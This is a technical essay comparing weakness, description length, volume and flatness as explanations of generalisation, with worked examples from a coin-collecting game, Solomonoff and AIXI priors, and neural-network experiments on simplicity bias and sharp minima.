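The new proof gives each policy (the thesis's word for a hypothesis) a "policy task", the largest task for which everything the policy permits is correct. It treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, even if their inputs differ, on the grounds that they represent the same goal in different circumstances. A policy that permits n of the outside outputs generalises to 2^n non-equivalent parents, so the weakest policy generalises to the most.

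In the coin game, new levels might make "coin only" possible, or "end only", or both, or neither. In each case, the designer may want any selection of the newly possible outcomes. If we include the case in which nothing new becomes possible, as the formula does, that gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 tasks. Each of the four goals is exactly right for four of the nine tasks, one in each case.

The nine tasks fall into four groups according to what the designer wants. Four tasks belong to "nothing new", two to "coin only", two to "end only", and one to "both".

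| Goal | Tasks for which it is exactly right | Groups in which it is right at least once |
|---|---|---|
| coin or end | 4 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| coin | 4 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| end | 4 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| coin and end | 4 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

The last column uses the thesis's formula, which counts the groups in which a goal is right for at least one task. "Coin or end" scores 4 because it is right for one task in every group, while "coin and end" scores 1 because the four tasks it is right for are all in the same group. But a goal that is right in one set of circumstances may be wrong in another. If the designer wants neither of the new outcomes, "coin or end" is correct only as long as nobody moves the coin, because then neither outcome can occur.

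Another step, that a policy correct for a task is also correct for every child of that task, fails for a related reason. By the thesis's definition, a child has some of its parent's inputs, and all its correct outputs are also correct in the parent. A task in which the designer wants the coin is therefore a child of the policy task of "coin or end". "Coin or end" is correct for the parent but not for the child, because it permits "end only". The repair does not change the conclusion that weakness maximises compatibility but has no advantage in exact correctness under a uniform distribution over tasks.

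### Theorems about demands

Bennett's 2026 papers change the assumptions instead. They describe the future as a series of demands, which are outputs that a policy will have to permit. In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett proves that weakness is minimax-optimal (has the best worst case) when demands are exchangeable, meaning that they meet the swapping condition mentioned earlier. This condition covers the independent outcomes of the previous calculation, for any single p, as well as many other cases.

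Under this assumption, weaker policies do better because they permit more of the sets of outputs that the future might demand. Suppose there are ten unseen outputs and the future will demand three of them, with every set of three equally likely. There are 120 such sets. A policy that permits eight of the ten outputs contains 56 of the sets, so it has a 47% chance of being compatible. A policy that permits five contains ten of the sets, which gives it an 8% chance. Weaker policies also do better for any other number of demands. The assumption doesn't require a uniform distribution over tasks, so it is a real advance on the 2023 one.

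Under the same assumption, the weakest policy need not be the most likely to be exactly correct. If the designer wants exactly three of the ten outputs, only a policy that permits exactly three can be right, and it has a 1 in 120 chance. A policy that permits all ten is certain to be too loose. Exchangeability also rules out any reason to prefer "coin" to "end", since swapping "coin only" and "end only" turns one goal into the other.

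The result described earlier about several independent contexts is Theorem 8 of the paper on freedom. Under this theorem, if a policy fits the observed contexts, its probability of meeting all the new demands is exactly proportional to its freedom. Bennett acknowledges that the ordering depends on how the demands arise. Suppose there are three new contexts with seven possible outputs each. One policy permits all seven outputs in the first context and one in each of the others. A second permits three, three and two. The first permits nine outputs in total and the second eight. But the first has a freedom of 127 × 1 × 1 = 127 and the second has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147, so by the theorem the second is more likely to meet the demands. If the demands instead come from one pool, so that every set of context-output pairs is equally likely, only the totals matter and the first policy is about twice as likely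 to succeed.

Theorem 8 does not penalise extra outputs. If it did, and only the demanded outputs were acceptable, the policies would tie again. In a context with seven possible outputs there are 127 possible demands, and each policy matches exactly one of them. The paper's abstract is less precise, since it reports a formal proof that the weakest models are "likeliest to generalise" without mentioning compatibility.

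Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, used a simulation to test how far the advantage of weakness depends on all unseen constraints being equally likely. He generated small random languages, each with 9 to 13 programs, and compared the weakest correct policy with the shortest. The two differed on about 31% of the tasks. He measured regret, the shortfall from the best available policy, in bits, where each bit halves the odds of generalising. When the constraints were equally likely, the weakest policy had no regret and the shortest averaged 13.0 bits. The weakest policy still did well when their probabilities differed, averaging 0.23 bits of regret against 7.3 for the shortest, and it was the best available policy about 92% of the time.

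However, the score again appears to be one-sided, because it penalises wrong exclusions but not wrong permissions. Excluding an outcome that has a one-half chance of being demanded lowers the score by one bit. Under the unequal chances that Bennett used, an exclusion lowers it by about 0.54 bits on average. Multiplying 13.0 by 0.54 gives 7.0, close to the 7.3 he reports. Those chances averaged about 26%, which is below one half, so the more specific policy should usually have scored higher if wrong permissions had also been penalised.

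### Goals that include prohibitions

Compatibility is a sensible measure when something else will narrow the choice later. An employer who leaves a good candidate off a shortlist loses them, but can still reject a bad candidate at the interview. In Bennett's language, a learner narrows a hypothesis by adding programs to it. These constraints can make the hypothesis exact if it already permits everything the designer wants, but they cannot restore a wanted outcome that it excludes.

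But many goals consist largely of prohibitions, which examples seldom reveal. People who show a machine how to tidy a disk do not normally demonstrate deleting the backups. Bennett's learner can infer some prohibitions from the list of correct decisions in training, but it has no such list in a new situation. There, the weakest hypothesis permits whatever the examples have not ruled out, as far as the vocabulary allows.

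Suppose an assistant gains twenty new abilities, and its owner would approve of each with probability 0.95, independently. Since 0.95 is far above one half, the goal that permits all twenty is the most likely to be exactly right, and it is certain to be compatible. Yet the chance that the owner approves of all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so this goal probably permits at least one thing the owner would forbid. If each wrong permission does 1,000 units of harm and each wrong refusal does 1, the expected harm is 1,000 from permitting everything and 19 from refusing everything. The assistant should then refuse all twenty until it has asked, even though its owner would probably have approved of nineteen.

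## How far each measure depends on the language

The calculations for the coin game started from a given list of outcomes to count and a given vocabulary for describing them. Changing either can change which goal a measure favours, even if the game and the designer's wishes stay the same. For example, weighting by length favoured "end" by 4,096 to 1 only because the vocabulary had no word for coins.

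The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For Solomonoff's prior, the language is the universal computer that runs the programs, and there are infinitely many such computers.

### A constant that can be very large

Defenders of description length usually reply with the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the string x on the universal computer U. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

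|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) gives the standard proof. U can run any program written for V if an interpreter for V comes before it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same number of bits whatever x is. The same argument with U and V swapped proves the other half of the result.

By the theorem, the choice of language matters little when there is a lot of data. A 1,000-byte interpreter is 8,000 bits long, less than 0.1% of a ten-million-bit description. Those extra 8,000 bits raise the earlier limit on a learner's total prediction error by about 5,500, however long the learner runs.

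Goals are much shorter than that. If a dozen bits separate "coin" from "end", a constant of 8,000 bits leaves open which is simpler. More training levels would not settle this, because both goals fit them.

Muhlstein proves a general version of this point. Given any finite set of hypotheses that fit a finite set of observations, one can choose a universal language that puts their lengths in any desired order. This is possible because a language is a rule that matches strings to hypotheses, and rearranging finitely many of the matches leaves a valid language. Choosing the simplest language doesn't settle the matter, because every language is the simplest by its own measure, under which all the others need an interpreter.

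Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine gives it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The machine can be altered so that the one-bit program 0 prints s, while a 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The altered machine is still universal, but it gives s a probability above one half.

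Such a machine looks contrived, and *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) expresses the hope that the constant stays small between "natural" programming languages. Müller tried to define naturalness mathematically. The altered machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the reverse takes about a million, so perhaps a machine is unnatural if other machines need many bits to imitate it. He studied a random walk in which each machine leads to machines it can imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent on each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

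The walk between machines does not settle. Müller constructs an endless series of machines, each of which mostly imitates the next, and the walk can drift along this series forever. The walk does settle on some smaller sets of machines, but permuting the machines' outputs gives another set that is just as good. He interprets this as freedom to rename the objects that the strings describe, and argues that every other method will leave the same ambiguity. Swapping the names of "coin" and "end" is one such renaming.

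Whatever its language, any learner that someone can build will also fail to learn at least one sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg (2026) presents the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Solomonoff Induction*. For any predictor that a program can compute, another program can generate a sequence in which every symbol is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, so the predictor never learns the sequence. Solomonoff's prior avoids this only because no program can compute it.

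### When the learner also acts

A poor choice of language causes a predictor to make a limited number of extra mistakes, but it can harm an agent far more. AIXI, the ideal agent based on Solomonoff's prior, chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the results of actions it has taken.

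Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior", which works as follows when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as "always run right", and any ordinary universal prior.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior expects for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent departs from it, the reward drops to zero forever.
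3. Build a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior is universal too.
4. While the agent follows the policy, the two components make identical predictions. No observation can shift belief between them, and the punishing environment keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε).
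5. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects the policy to earn more than ε, it never departs.

In CoinRun with moved coins, an agent that only runs right still gets the coin in more than half of the levels. If each level is treated as one step with a reward of 1 for the coin, and ε = 0.01, an AIXI with this prior would run right forever, even though its reward depended only on the coin and it could do better by turning back.

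Requiring a small constant would not rule this prior out. The dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary one when ε is 0.01. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic one, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of a description of the policy, ε and the ordinary machine, and a policy such as "always run right" is short to describe. Leike and Hutter add that requiring short interpreters only moves the problem to the choice of a reference machine.

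The result also undermines claims that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Legg–Hutter intelligence is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and on some machines an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

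Extra exploration is a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that one were real. But Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent, whose guarantee holds for every choice of machine, must sometimes take actions that it expects to turn out extremely badly. A bad enough prior could also keep an agent from asking about its goal, even when it is allowed to, because asking is an action too and the prior could make it look disastrous.

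### Is complexity an illusion?

Simple hypotheses often generalise well in practice, which is puzzling if simplicity depends on the language. Bennett (2024) offers an explanation in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, based on two propositions and a less formal argument.

The first proposition is about a vocabulary with no limits. In Bennett's system, a program is the set of states in which it is true. Any combination of programs also corresponds to a set of states, and without limits on the vocabulary that set is itself a program with its own symbol, so every hypothesis can be written as a single symbol. In the coin game, "coin", "end", "coin or end" and "coin and end" would all have length 1, but their weaknesses would not change. Bennett concludes that complexity is "an illusion created by abstraction", where abstraction means any restriction on the vocabulary.

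This depends on measuring length in symbols. If length is measured in bits, a language can still give each of the sixteen possible goals a 4-bit name, so the tie remains. But no binary language can give infinitely many hypotheses names of equal length, because there are only 2^k strings of k bits. Whatever length limit we choose, all but finitely many hypotheses must have names longer than that. The proposition is therefore most convincing for small, finite problems, where the choice of names can completely determine the ranking.

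The proof also mistakenly treats two statements as having the same extension whenever they are true in the same states. The paper defines an extension as a set of completions, and every statement is a completion of itself, so two different statements never have exactly the same completions, as Bennett notes in a proof in the 2026 paper on freedom. Suppose there are three states and every program is allowed. The statements {{1, 2}, {2, 3}} and {{2}} are both true only in state 2, but the first has 4 completions and the second has 8. The proposition holds if an extension is instead the set of states in which a statement is true, which amounts to counting full descriptions, as in the coin game.

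The second proposition concerns finite vocabularies, which cannot have a symbol for everything. If the available symbols go to weak constraints, short hypotheses will tend to be weak, and so will generalise well even if weakness is the only cause of good generalisation. Bennett compares this to the link between ambulance rides and death, which exists only because serious injuries lead to both.

His proof uses a vocabulary of two programs, one true in states 1, 2 and 4 and the other in states 1, 3 and 4. Each program alone has two completions and the pair has one, so the shorter statements are weaker. This proves that such vocabularies exist, but not that they are common. The example is also an easy case, because dropping a program from a statement always makes it shorter and never makes it stricter. In other vocabularies, narrow conditions have short names.

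Bennett argues, without proof, that real vocabularies favour weak constraints because engineers design computer languages to be versatile and natural selection favours adaptable organisms. Bennett adds that a large vocabulary slows learning, so the few available words should go to constraints with many uses. These reasons are plausible, but the paper does not measure any real vocabulary. It also relies on the 2023 proof that weakness maximises the chance of generalising. That proof holds for compatibility but not for exact correctness.

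Another possible explanation for the same facts is that people give short names to things they mention often, so short descriptions generalise because they pick out common things. "Coin", for example, is a short word for a rather narrow category.

### Does weakness escape the problem?

Renaming, at least, does not change a goal's weakness. Replacing "coin" with a twenty-letter word makes the goal longer, but it still permits the same outcomes. Bennett's 2026 paper similarly proves that recoding the internal variables of a model that generates outputs does not change the model's freedom if the output probabilities stay the same.

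Adding a distinction to the vocabulary can change which goal is weaker. Suppose the coin game's vocabulary gains words for whether a coin found away from the end was on a ledge, on the ground or in a pit. "Coin only" is now three outcomes, so "coin" permits four outcomes and "end" permits two. By the count in Bennett's 2023 proof, "coin" becomes four times as likely to generalise as "end". If the vocabulary instead distinguishes ten ways to reach the end without the coin, "end" becomes 2^9, or 512, times as likely to generalise as "coin" by the same count.

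Bennett acknowledges this dependence in the 2026 paper and requires researchers to fix the language before they compare models. They also have to fix a rule for which outputs count as permitted, because many models give every output at least a tiny probability. In one experiment he drew 240 samples in each context and counted an output as permitted if at least one sample fell within a distance of 0.64. A different distance or number of samples could have changed the measured freedom. Fixing these choices in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to get a preferred answer, but it doesn't show which choices are right.

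Some comparisons of weakness stay the same when the vocabulary changes. When completions are full descriptions, "coin or end" is at least as weak as "coin" however the vocabulary divides up the outcomes, because it permits everything that "coin" permits. This can fail under the definition in the 2023 paper.

### Recounting the lettered example

Under Definition 2 in that paper, partial descriptions also count as completions. But in the example with lettered programs, Bennett lists only the six full descriptions as the language. This list omits {z} and {j, k}, the two hypotheses he compares. The table gives both counts and adds a third hypothesis, {j}.

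| Hypothesis | Length | Completions among the six full descriptions | Completions under Definition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {j} | 1 | 5 | 158 |
| {j, k} | 2 | 4 | 77 |
| {z} | 1 | 2 | 112 |

The program z appears in two full descriptions, each with six other programs, so each description contains 2^6 = 64 statements that include z. The two descriptions share 16 of these, so the total is 64 + 64 − 16 = 112. For {j, k}, four descriptions contribute 32 + 32 + 16 + 16 = 96 statements, and correcting for overlaps gives 96 − 22 + 4 − 1 = 77.

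The order of {z} and {j, k} has reversed, and {z} is now both shorter and weaker. Yet z is true only where j and k are both true, so {j, k} rules out strictly less. Definition 2 gives the opposite ranking because a state with more true programs has more subsets to count, and both states in which z is true have seven. Redundant words also change the count. In the coin game's five-program vocabulary, {coin} has 10 completions under this definition, while {coin, coin or end}, which means the same thing, has 5. Weakness counted this way therefore depends partly on form, which is Bennett's objection to description length.

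The two hypotheses are also no longer models of the same task. Two models of one task would permit the same statements within the child's two situations, but {z} permits 32 and {j, k} permits 16, and they share only 8.

Counting full descriptions avoids these problems, but Bennett does not list the hypothesis {j}, which also separates the two correct decisions from the incorrect one. Under this count, {j} is the weakest model and ties with {z} as the shortest. A learner that minimises length might still pick {z}, but the example no longer shows that the weakest model has to be longer.

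Adding {a, d} to the child's situations repairs the example with a small change, because it makes the description "a, f, c, d, j" possible. If that description counts as a wrong decision, {j} no longer fits, {z} is the only one-symbol model, and {j, k} is the weakest. Bennett is therefore right that the shortest hypothesis can differ from the weakest when completions are full descriptions.

### A setting where simple rules are general

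Whether simplicity and generality conflict also depends on how one measures simplicity. In process discovery, a program infers the rules of a business process from records of past cases. In *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things*, Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021) infer these rules from both acceptable and unacceptable cases. A model is a set of constraints, such as "step c must occur" or "the case must start with step b", and it accepts a case that satisfies all of them.

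They call a model simpler if fewer constraints follow logically from it, counting its own. If two models tie, the one with fewer constraints of its own is simpler. A model is among the most general if no other solution's consequences are a proper subset of its consequences and none of its own constraints is redundant. They prove that the simplest solutions are always among the most general. If another solution's consequences were a proper subset of a model's, that solution would have fewer consequences and so be simpler.

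A model can be among the most general without being the simplest. Suppose one unacceptable case violates constraints 1 and 2, another violates constraints 1 and 3, and no constraint implies another. A model with only constraint 1 excludes both cases, and so does a model with constraints 2 and 3. Both models are among the most general, but only the first is the simplest.

In another of their examples, the acceptable case is the sequence b, a, c and the unacceptable one is a, b. "Step c must occur" and "the case must start with b" both fit, and neither accepts every case the other accepts. The first is simpler because the second also implies that b must occur. The first is also weaker by direct count, since it accepts 25 of the 39 possible cases with one to three steps and the second accepts 13. The theorem does not guarantee this, because a most general model need not accept the largest number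 of cases.

The same measure works well on Bennett's lettered example. There, b, d, j and k are true wherever z is true, so {z} has five consequences, {j, k} has two and {j} has one. Ranking by fewest consequences puts {j} first and {z} last, the same order as weakness over full descriptions. A narrow condition gains no advantage from having a short name, provided the vocabulary also has words for what the condition implies.

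### Whose distinctions count

Muhlstein describes a learner's alphabet as the distinctions it can perceive, and Bennett similarly ties a vocabulary to the learner's body. In his 2023 paper, Bennett extends the idea to neural networks, whose architecture determines which relations they can express. An engineer who chooses a camera or an architecture based on cost may therefore also be choosing how a robot counts outcomes.

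Those distinctions may have little to do with what people care about. Suppose a household robot has learned that its owner wants used cups in the sink and not on the floor. Both "sink or table" and "sink or dishwasher" fit what it has learned. If the robot records a cup's position on the table to the nearest centimetre, a 100 by 60 centimetre table provides 6,000 outcomes, while the dishwasher provides one. Weakness then favours "sink or table" by 2^5,999 to 1. The owner may see the table and the dishwasher as one outcome each, which would make the two goals equally weak.

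Description length also depends on the distinctions the learner makes. Using ordinary human words does not remove the difficulty, because people have short words for proxies as well as for intended goals.

The robot could merge all the positions on the table into one outcome, but it would first have to know that its owner regards them as equivalent. That is already information about what the owner wants, which differs from person to person. A blind owner who needs to find the cup in one exact place would want the robot to keep the 6,000 positions separate.

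## What trained neural networks prefer

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training data, but they don't list hypotheses or give each one a weight, so researchers have to measure the network's inductive bias. One method, which requires no training, is to set the network's parameters (the numbers that training normally adjusts) to random values and record which function the network computes. Repeating this many times shows which functions the architecture produces most often.

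### Random parameters, simple functions

Functions of seven yes-or-no inputs are small enough to study by sampling a network's parameters at random. Each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes it completely, and there are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. If random parameters produced them all equally often, a hundred million samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. In 2018 Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported that some functions come up repeatedly, and that these are simple. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites this result as evidence that simplicity bias helps networks generalise.

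They estimated a function's complexity, K, with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which relies on repeated patterns in the 128-bit string. K is very low for "always 0" and high for a string of coin tosses. The probability of a function was at most about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants. Solomonoff's prior falls with program length in much the same way.

Earlier work showed that networks have a simplicity bias, but not that the bias makes them generalise well, because nobody could change it while leaving the rest of the network alone. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) introduced a way to weaken it. The experiments used ten-layer networks whose neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped function. Such networks produce complex functions more often when their random initial parameters have a wider spread,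 so the experiments compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8.

Both networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and were then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. The network with the stronger simplicity bias made far fewer errors than the other on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones.

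Even with a spread of 8, where the bias toward simplicity was weaker, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Complex functions together still got most of the probability because there are so many of them. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The network came close to this balance with a spread of 1, but with a spread of 8, probability fell too slowly to offset the growing number of functions.

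The same balance helps explain why large networks do not overfit as badly as classical theory suggests. In one test, the researchers discarded every function above a complexity limit, then raised the limit. A learner that chose at random among the remaining functions got steadily worse once the limit passed the target function's complexity. The error of the network with the stronger bias toward simplicity hardly changed, because it rarely learned the more complex functions.

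Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this by the probability that random parameters produce a function of each level of complexity. The result closely matched what gradient descent found, across several targets and training set sizes. In these small networks, then, most of the preference was present before training began.

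The pattern also appeared on MNIST, a set of pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Networks with a wider initial spread generalised worse on both. On MNIST, the gap shrank when the researchers made the target more complex by corrupting labels. These networks were too large for the full calculation. The researchers also could not make the bias much stronger than normal, so they showed that weakening it harms generalisation but left open whether strengthening it would help.

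None of this is a preference for weak functions. Suppose an output of 1 means "permitted". If the parameters in the last layer are as likely to be positive as negative, reversing all their signs flips every answer and gives an equally probable network. A function that permits 120 of the 128 inputs therefore has the same probability as its opposite, which permits only the other eight. Before training, such a network is more likely to have a simple boundary between permitted and forbidden cases, but it is as likely to forbid most inputs as to permit most of them.

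### When the simple feature is the wrong one

A simple function can rely on a feature that stops working outside the training data. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes influential experiments from 2020 in which Harshay Shah and colleagues gave networks a choice between an easy feature, whose classes a straight line could separate, and a harder one that predicted the label better. The networks relied on the easy feature, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

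How long a network keeps to the easy feature should depend on the amount of data, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat a trained network as an MDL learner, an assumption they credit partly to work by Goldblum and colleagues in 2023. Such a learner minimises

(bits to state the rule) + N × (bits the rule wastes per example),

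where N is the number of training examples. The first term is paid once, so it matters less as N grows.

Suppose three rules can label a set of pictures. One uses colour, which is simple but unreliable. Another uses shape, which is what the designer has in mind. The last also reads a watermark that reveals where each picture came from, and so how far to trust its colour. With some invented costs, the totals are:

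| Rule | Bits to state | Bits wasted per picture | Total for 1,000 pictures | Total for 10,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 100 | 0.35 | 450 | 3,600 | 350,100 |
| shape | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 51,000 |
| watermark | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The learner uses colour up to 3,000 pictures, shape from 3,000 to 180,000, and the watermark after that. A preference for simplicity does harm when there are few pictures, because it keeps the learner on colour, but when there are many it protects the learner from the watermark rule, which is complicated and will fail on pictures from a new source.

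Marty and colleagues built a similar test from MNIST digits. The network had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and each image also had a colour and a watermark in its rightmost column of pixels. They could make the watermark arbitrarily hard to learn by enlarging the set of possible watermarks. As they added training data, the networks moved through the same series of solutions as an ideal compressor.

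More CoinRun training levels would not have this effect, because the transition requires at least some examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments that changed the bias directly. Training also adjusted the activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its input, to suit each dataset. The experiments covered tabular data, regression (predicting a quantity), tasks with shortcuts, and algorithmic tasks. The adjusted networks generalised better in all four by learning more complex functions. The researchers chose these problems because they expected simplicity bias to hurt there, so the results do not show how common such problems are. The results do show that a standard network's degree of simplicity bias is not best for everything.

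### Volume, flatness and weakness

Three quantities appear in explanations of why networks generalise and are easy to confuse. The *volume* of a function is the share of parameter settings that produce it, which Mingard and colleagues estimated by random sampling. *Flatness* describes the surroundings of a single parameter setting. A setting lies in a flat region if small changes to the parameters barely raise the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and in a sharp region otherwise. *Weakness* is the number of outputs that the function permits, and it depends on the parameters only through the function they produce.

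Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed how far flatness can come apart from behaviour. Consider a network with one hidden neuron, which computes

f(x) = θ₂ × max(0, θ₁x).

The max function is called a ReLU. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can multiply θ₁ by 10 and divide θ₂ by 10 without changing f(x) for any x. For example, the settings (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give f(1) = 6.

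The loss surface curves very differently around the two settings. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with a correct answer of 6, and the loss is half the squared error. Both settings have zero loss, but the curvature in the steepest direction, θ₁² + θ₂², is 13 for the first and about 400 for the second. The second is about 31 times as sharp, even though both settings give the same prediction for every input.

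| Quantity | Belongs to | Effect of this rescaling | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | a function | none | how the random parameters are drawn |
| Flatness | one parameter setting | can be very large | the scale of the parameters |
| Weakness | a function | none | which outputs count as distinct |

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett reports that rescaling can increase a network's measured sharpness a hundredfold without changing a single prediction, and argues against flatness on the grounds that something so easy to manufacture "cannot be the cause of anything". That conclusion is too strong. The rescaling proves that flatness is not necessary for good generalisation, since any good ReLU network has a sharp copy that makes the same predictions. But ordinary training does not rescale networks this way, and flatness might still make a difference among the parameter settings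 that training reaches.

Flat regions usually have more volume than sharp ones. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds flat solutions because this makes them easy to hit, and they happen to generalise well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volumes of solutions for different amounts of training data. With little data, sharp solutions that generalise well existed, but their volume was so small that training was unlikely to find them. More data made these solutions large relative to the alternatives.

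Theoretical results are mixed on whether flat solutions generalise well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that flatness provably implies good generalisation for some two-layer networks, but that the flattest solutions of others generalise badly. In some of those other networks, training methods that minimise sharpness still led to good generalisation, so something besides flatness must have helped. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs examples, in a much simpler mathematical setting, where flat solutions fail to generalise and sharp ones generalise perfectly.

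How sharp a good solution should be may also depend on the complexity of the function. *A Function Centric Perspective On Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, 2025) concludes that sharper solutions can reflect a better bias, especially when training includes regularisation (a penalty or constraint intended to improve generalisation). Standard training also may not favour flat solutions at all. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a 2026 analysis in which training settles where its gradients fluctuate least, and these places are flat only under special conditions.

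### Flat networks that only memorised

If flatness causes generalisation, making a network flatter should make it generalise. Harwani (2026) tested this in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* by studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. The task was addition modulo 97 or 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by that number, so 90 + 10 gives 3 modulo 97. The networks were small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers.

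Some runs used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), some used weight decay, and some used both. At each step, SAM looks for the highest loss within a small radius of the current parameters and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, which pushes training towards flat regions. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step.

None of the 180 runs with SAM alone learned the general rule, at any of nine radii, while 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did, with or without SAM. In one-layer networks on the larger clock, SAM with the largest radius produced much flatter networks than weight decay alone, with curvature more than 4,000 times lower. But those networks got only about 42% of unseen sums right, while the weight-decay networks got essentially all of them.

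SAM did help once weight decay was present. In one setting, networks trained with both learned the rule about four times sooner, after roughly 2,800 passes through the data instead of 11,200. (Each step of SAM takes about twice as much computation, so the saving in time was smaller.)

Harwani also proves that flatness can fail to distinguish memorising from learning even in a tiny network. Each input is a list of values that are either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. A memorising network has one neuron for each training example and outputs zero for everything else. A generalising network can use just four neurons, one for each combination of the first two values. With ten values per input, 100 training examples and a scale of 1, the total curvature is 12 for both networks. The sum of the squared parameters is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the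 generalising one, so weight decay strongly favours the generalising network.

The proof also suggests why SAM speeds things up. SAM behaves as if the loss surface were more curved than it is. Within a certain range of curvatures, SAM therefore moves away from the memorising solution, while ordinary gradient descent would stay there. SAM moves away only after weight decay has shrunk the parameters enough.

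The clock experiments are strong evidence against flatness as a sufficient cause. They do not show that weakness is the actual cause, because Harwani measured the size of the parameters and not how many outputs each network permitted. If anything, the four-neuron solution seems to support simplicity, since it is the smaller network. Harwani suspects that parameter size is only a proxy for a network's capacity, and notes that another training method has found general solutions with much larger parameters. The image and language experiments in the same paper confirmed that SAM speeds up learning but could not isolate the cause.

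### A hundred networks on each dataset

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett compared weakness, sharpness and simplicity as predictors of generalisation by training 100 networks with the same architecture and training method. On MNIST (images of digits), weakness correlated with generalisation at ρ = 0.374 and sharpness at ρ = −0.226, while simplicity did not predict it (p = 0.848). On Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes), the correlation for weakness was 0.384, and simplicity was somewhat predictive.

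A correlation of 0.374 is unlikely to be chance in a sample of 100, but it accounts for only about 14% of the variation between networks. The negative correlation for sharpness means that sharper networks generalised worse, as believers in flat minima expect, so this result is less damaging to the older view than the paper's title suggests. By a standard calculation, the 95% intervals are about 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and 0.03 to 0.40 for flatness. These overlap a good deal, so weakness did better in this sample but may not be the better predictor in general.

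Sharpness has predicted generalization much less well in other work. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) compares 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. Their error rates on one test ranged from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 on any test. The study did not measure weakness, so it doesn't show whether weakness would have predicted the differences.

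The MNIST figures also depend on how one measures weakness. Bennett defines it here as the volume of completions compatible with the learned function in the learner's language. A digit classifier names exactly one digit for each picture, so counting its answers would give all 100 networks the same score. Counting every digit to which it assigns nonzero probability would also produce a tie, at ten digits per picture. Ranking the networks by weakness therefore requires a finer measure, and a different measure could give a different correlation.

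Bennett also makes an argument based on batch size (the number of examples used in each training step), which researchers have long linked to flatness. On MNIST, the advantage associated with batch size fell from 1.6 percentage points with 2,000 training examples to 0.02 with 60,000. Bennett concludes that flatness is a confounder, because a real cause would not depend on the amount of data. But any inductive bias should matter less as data accumulates, since fewer hypotheses still fit. Bennett's reasoning would also rule out weakness as a cause if its advantage shrank with more data.

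### Training that rewards a wider range of outputs

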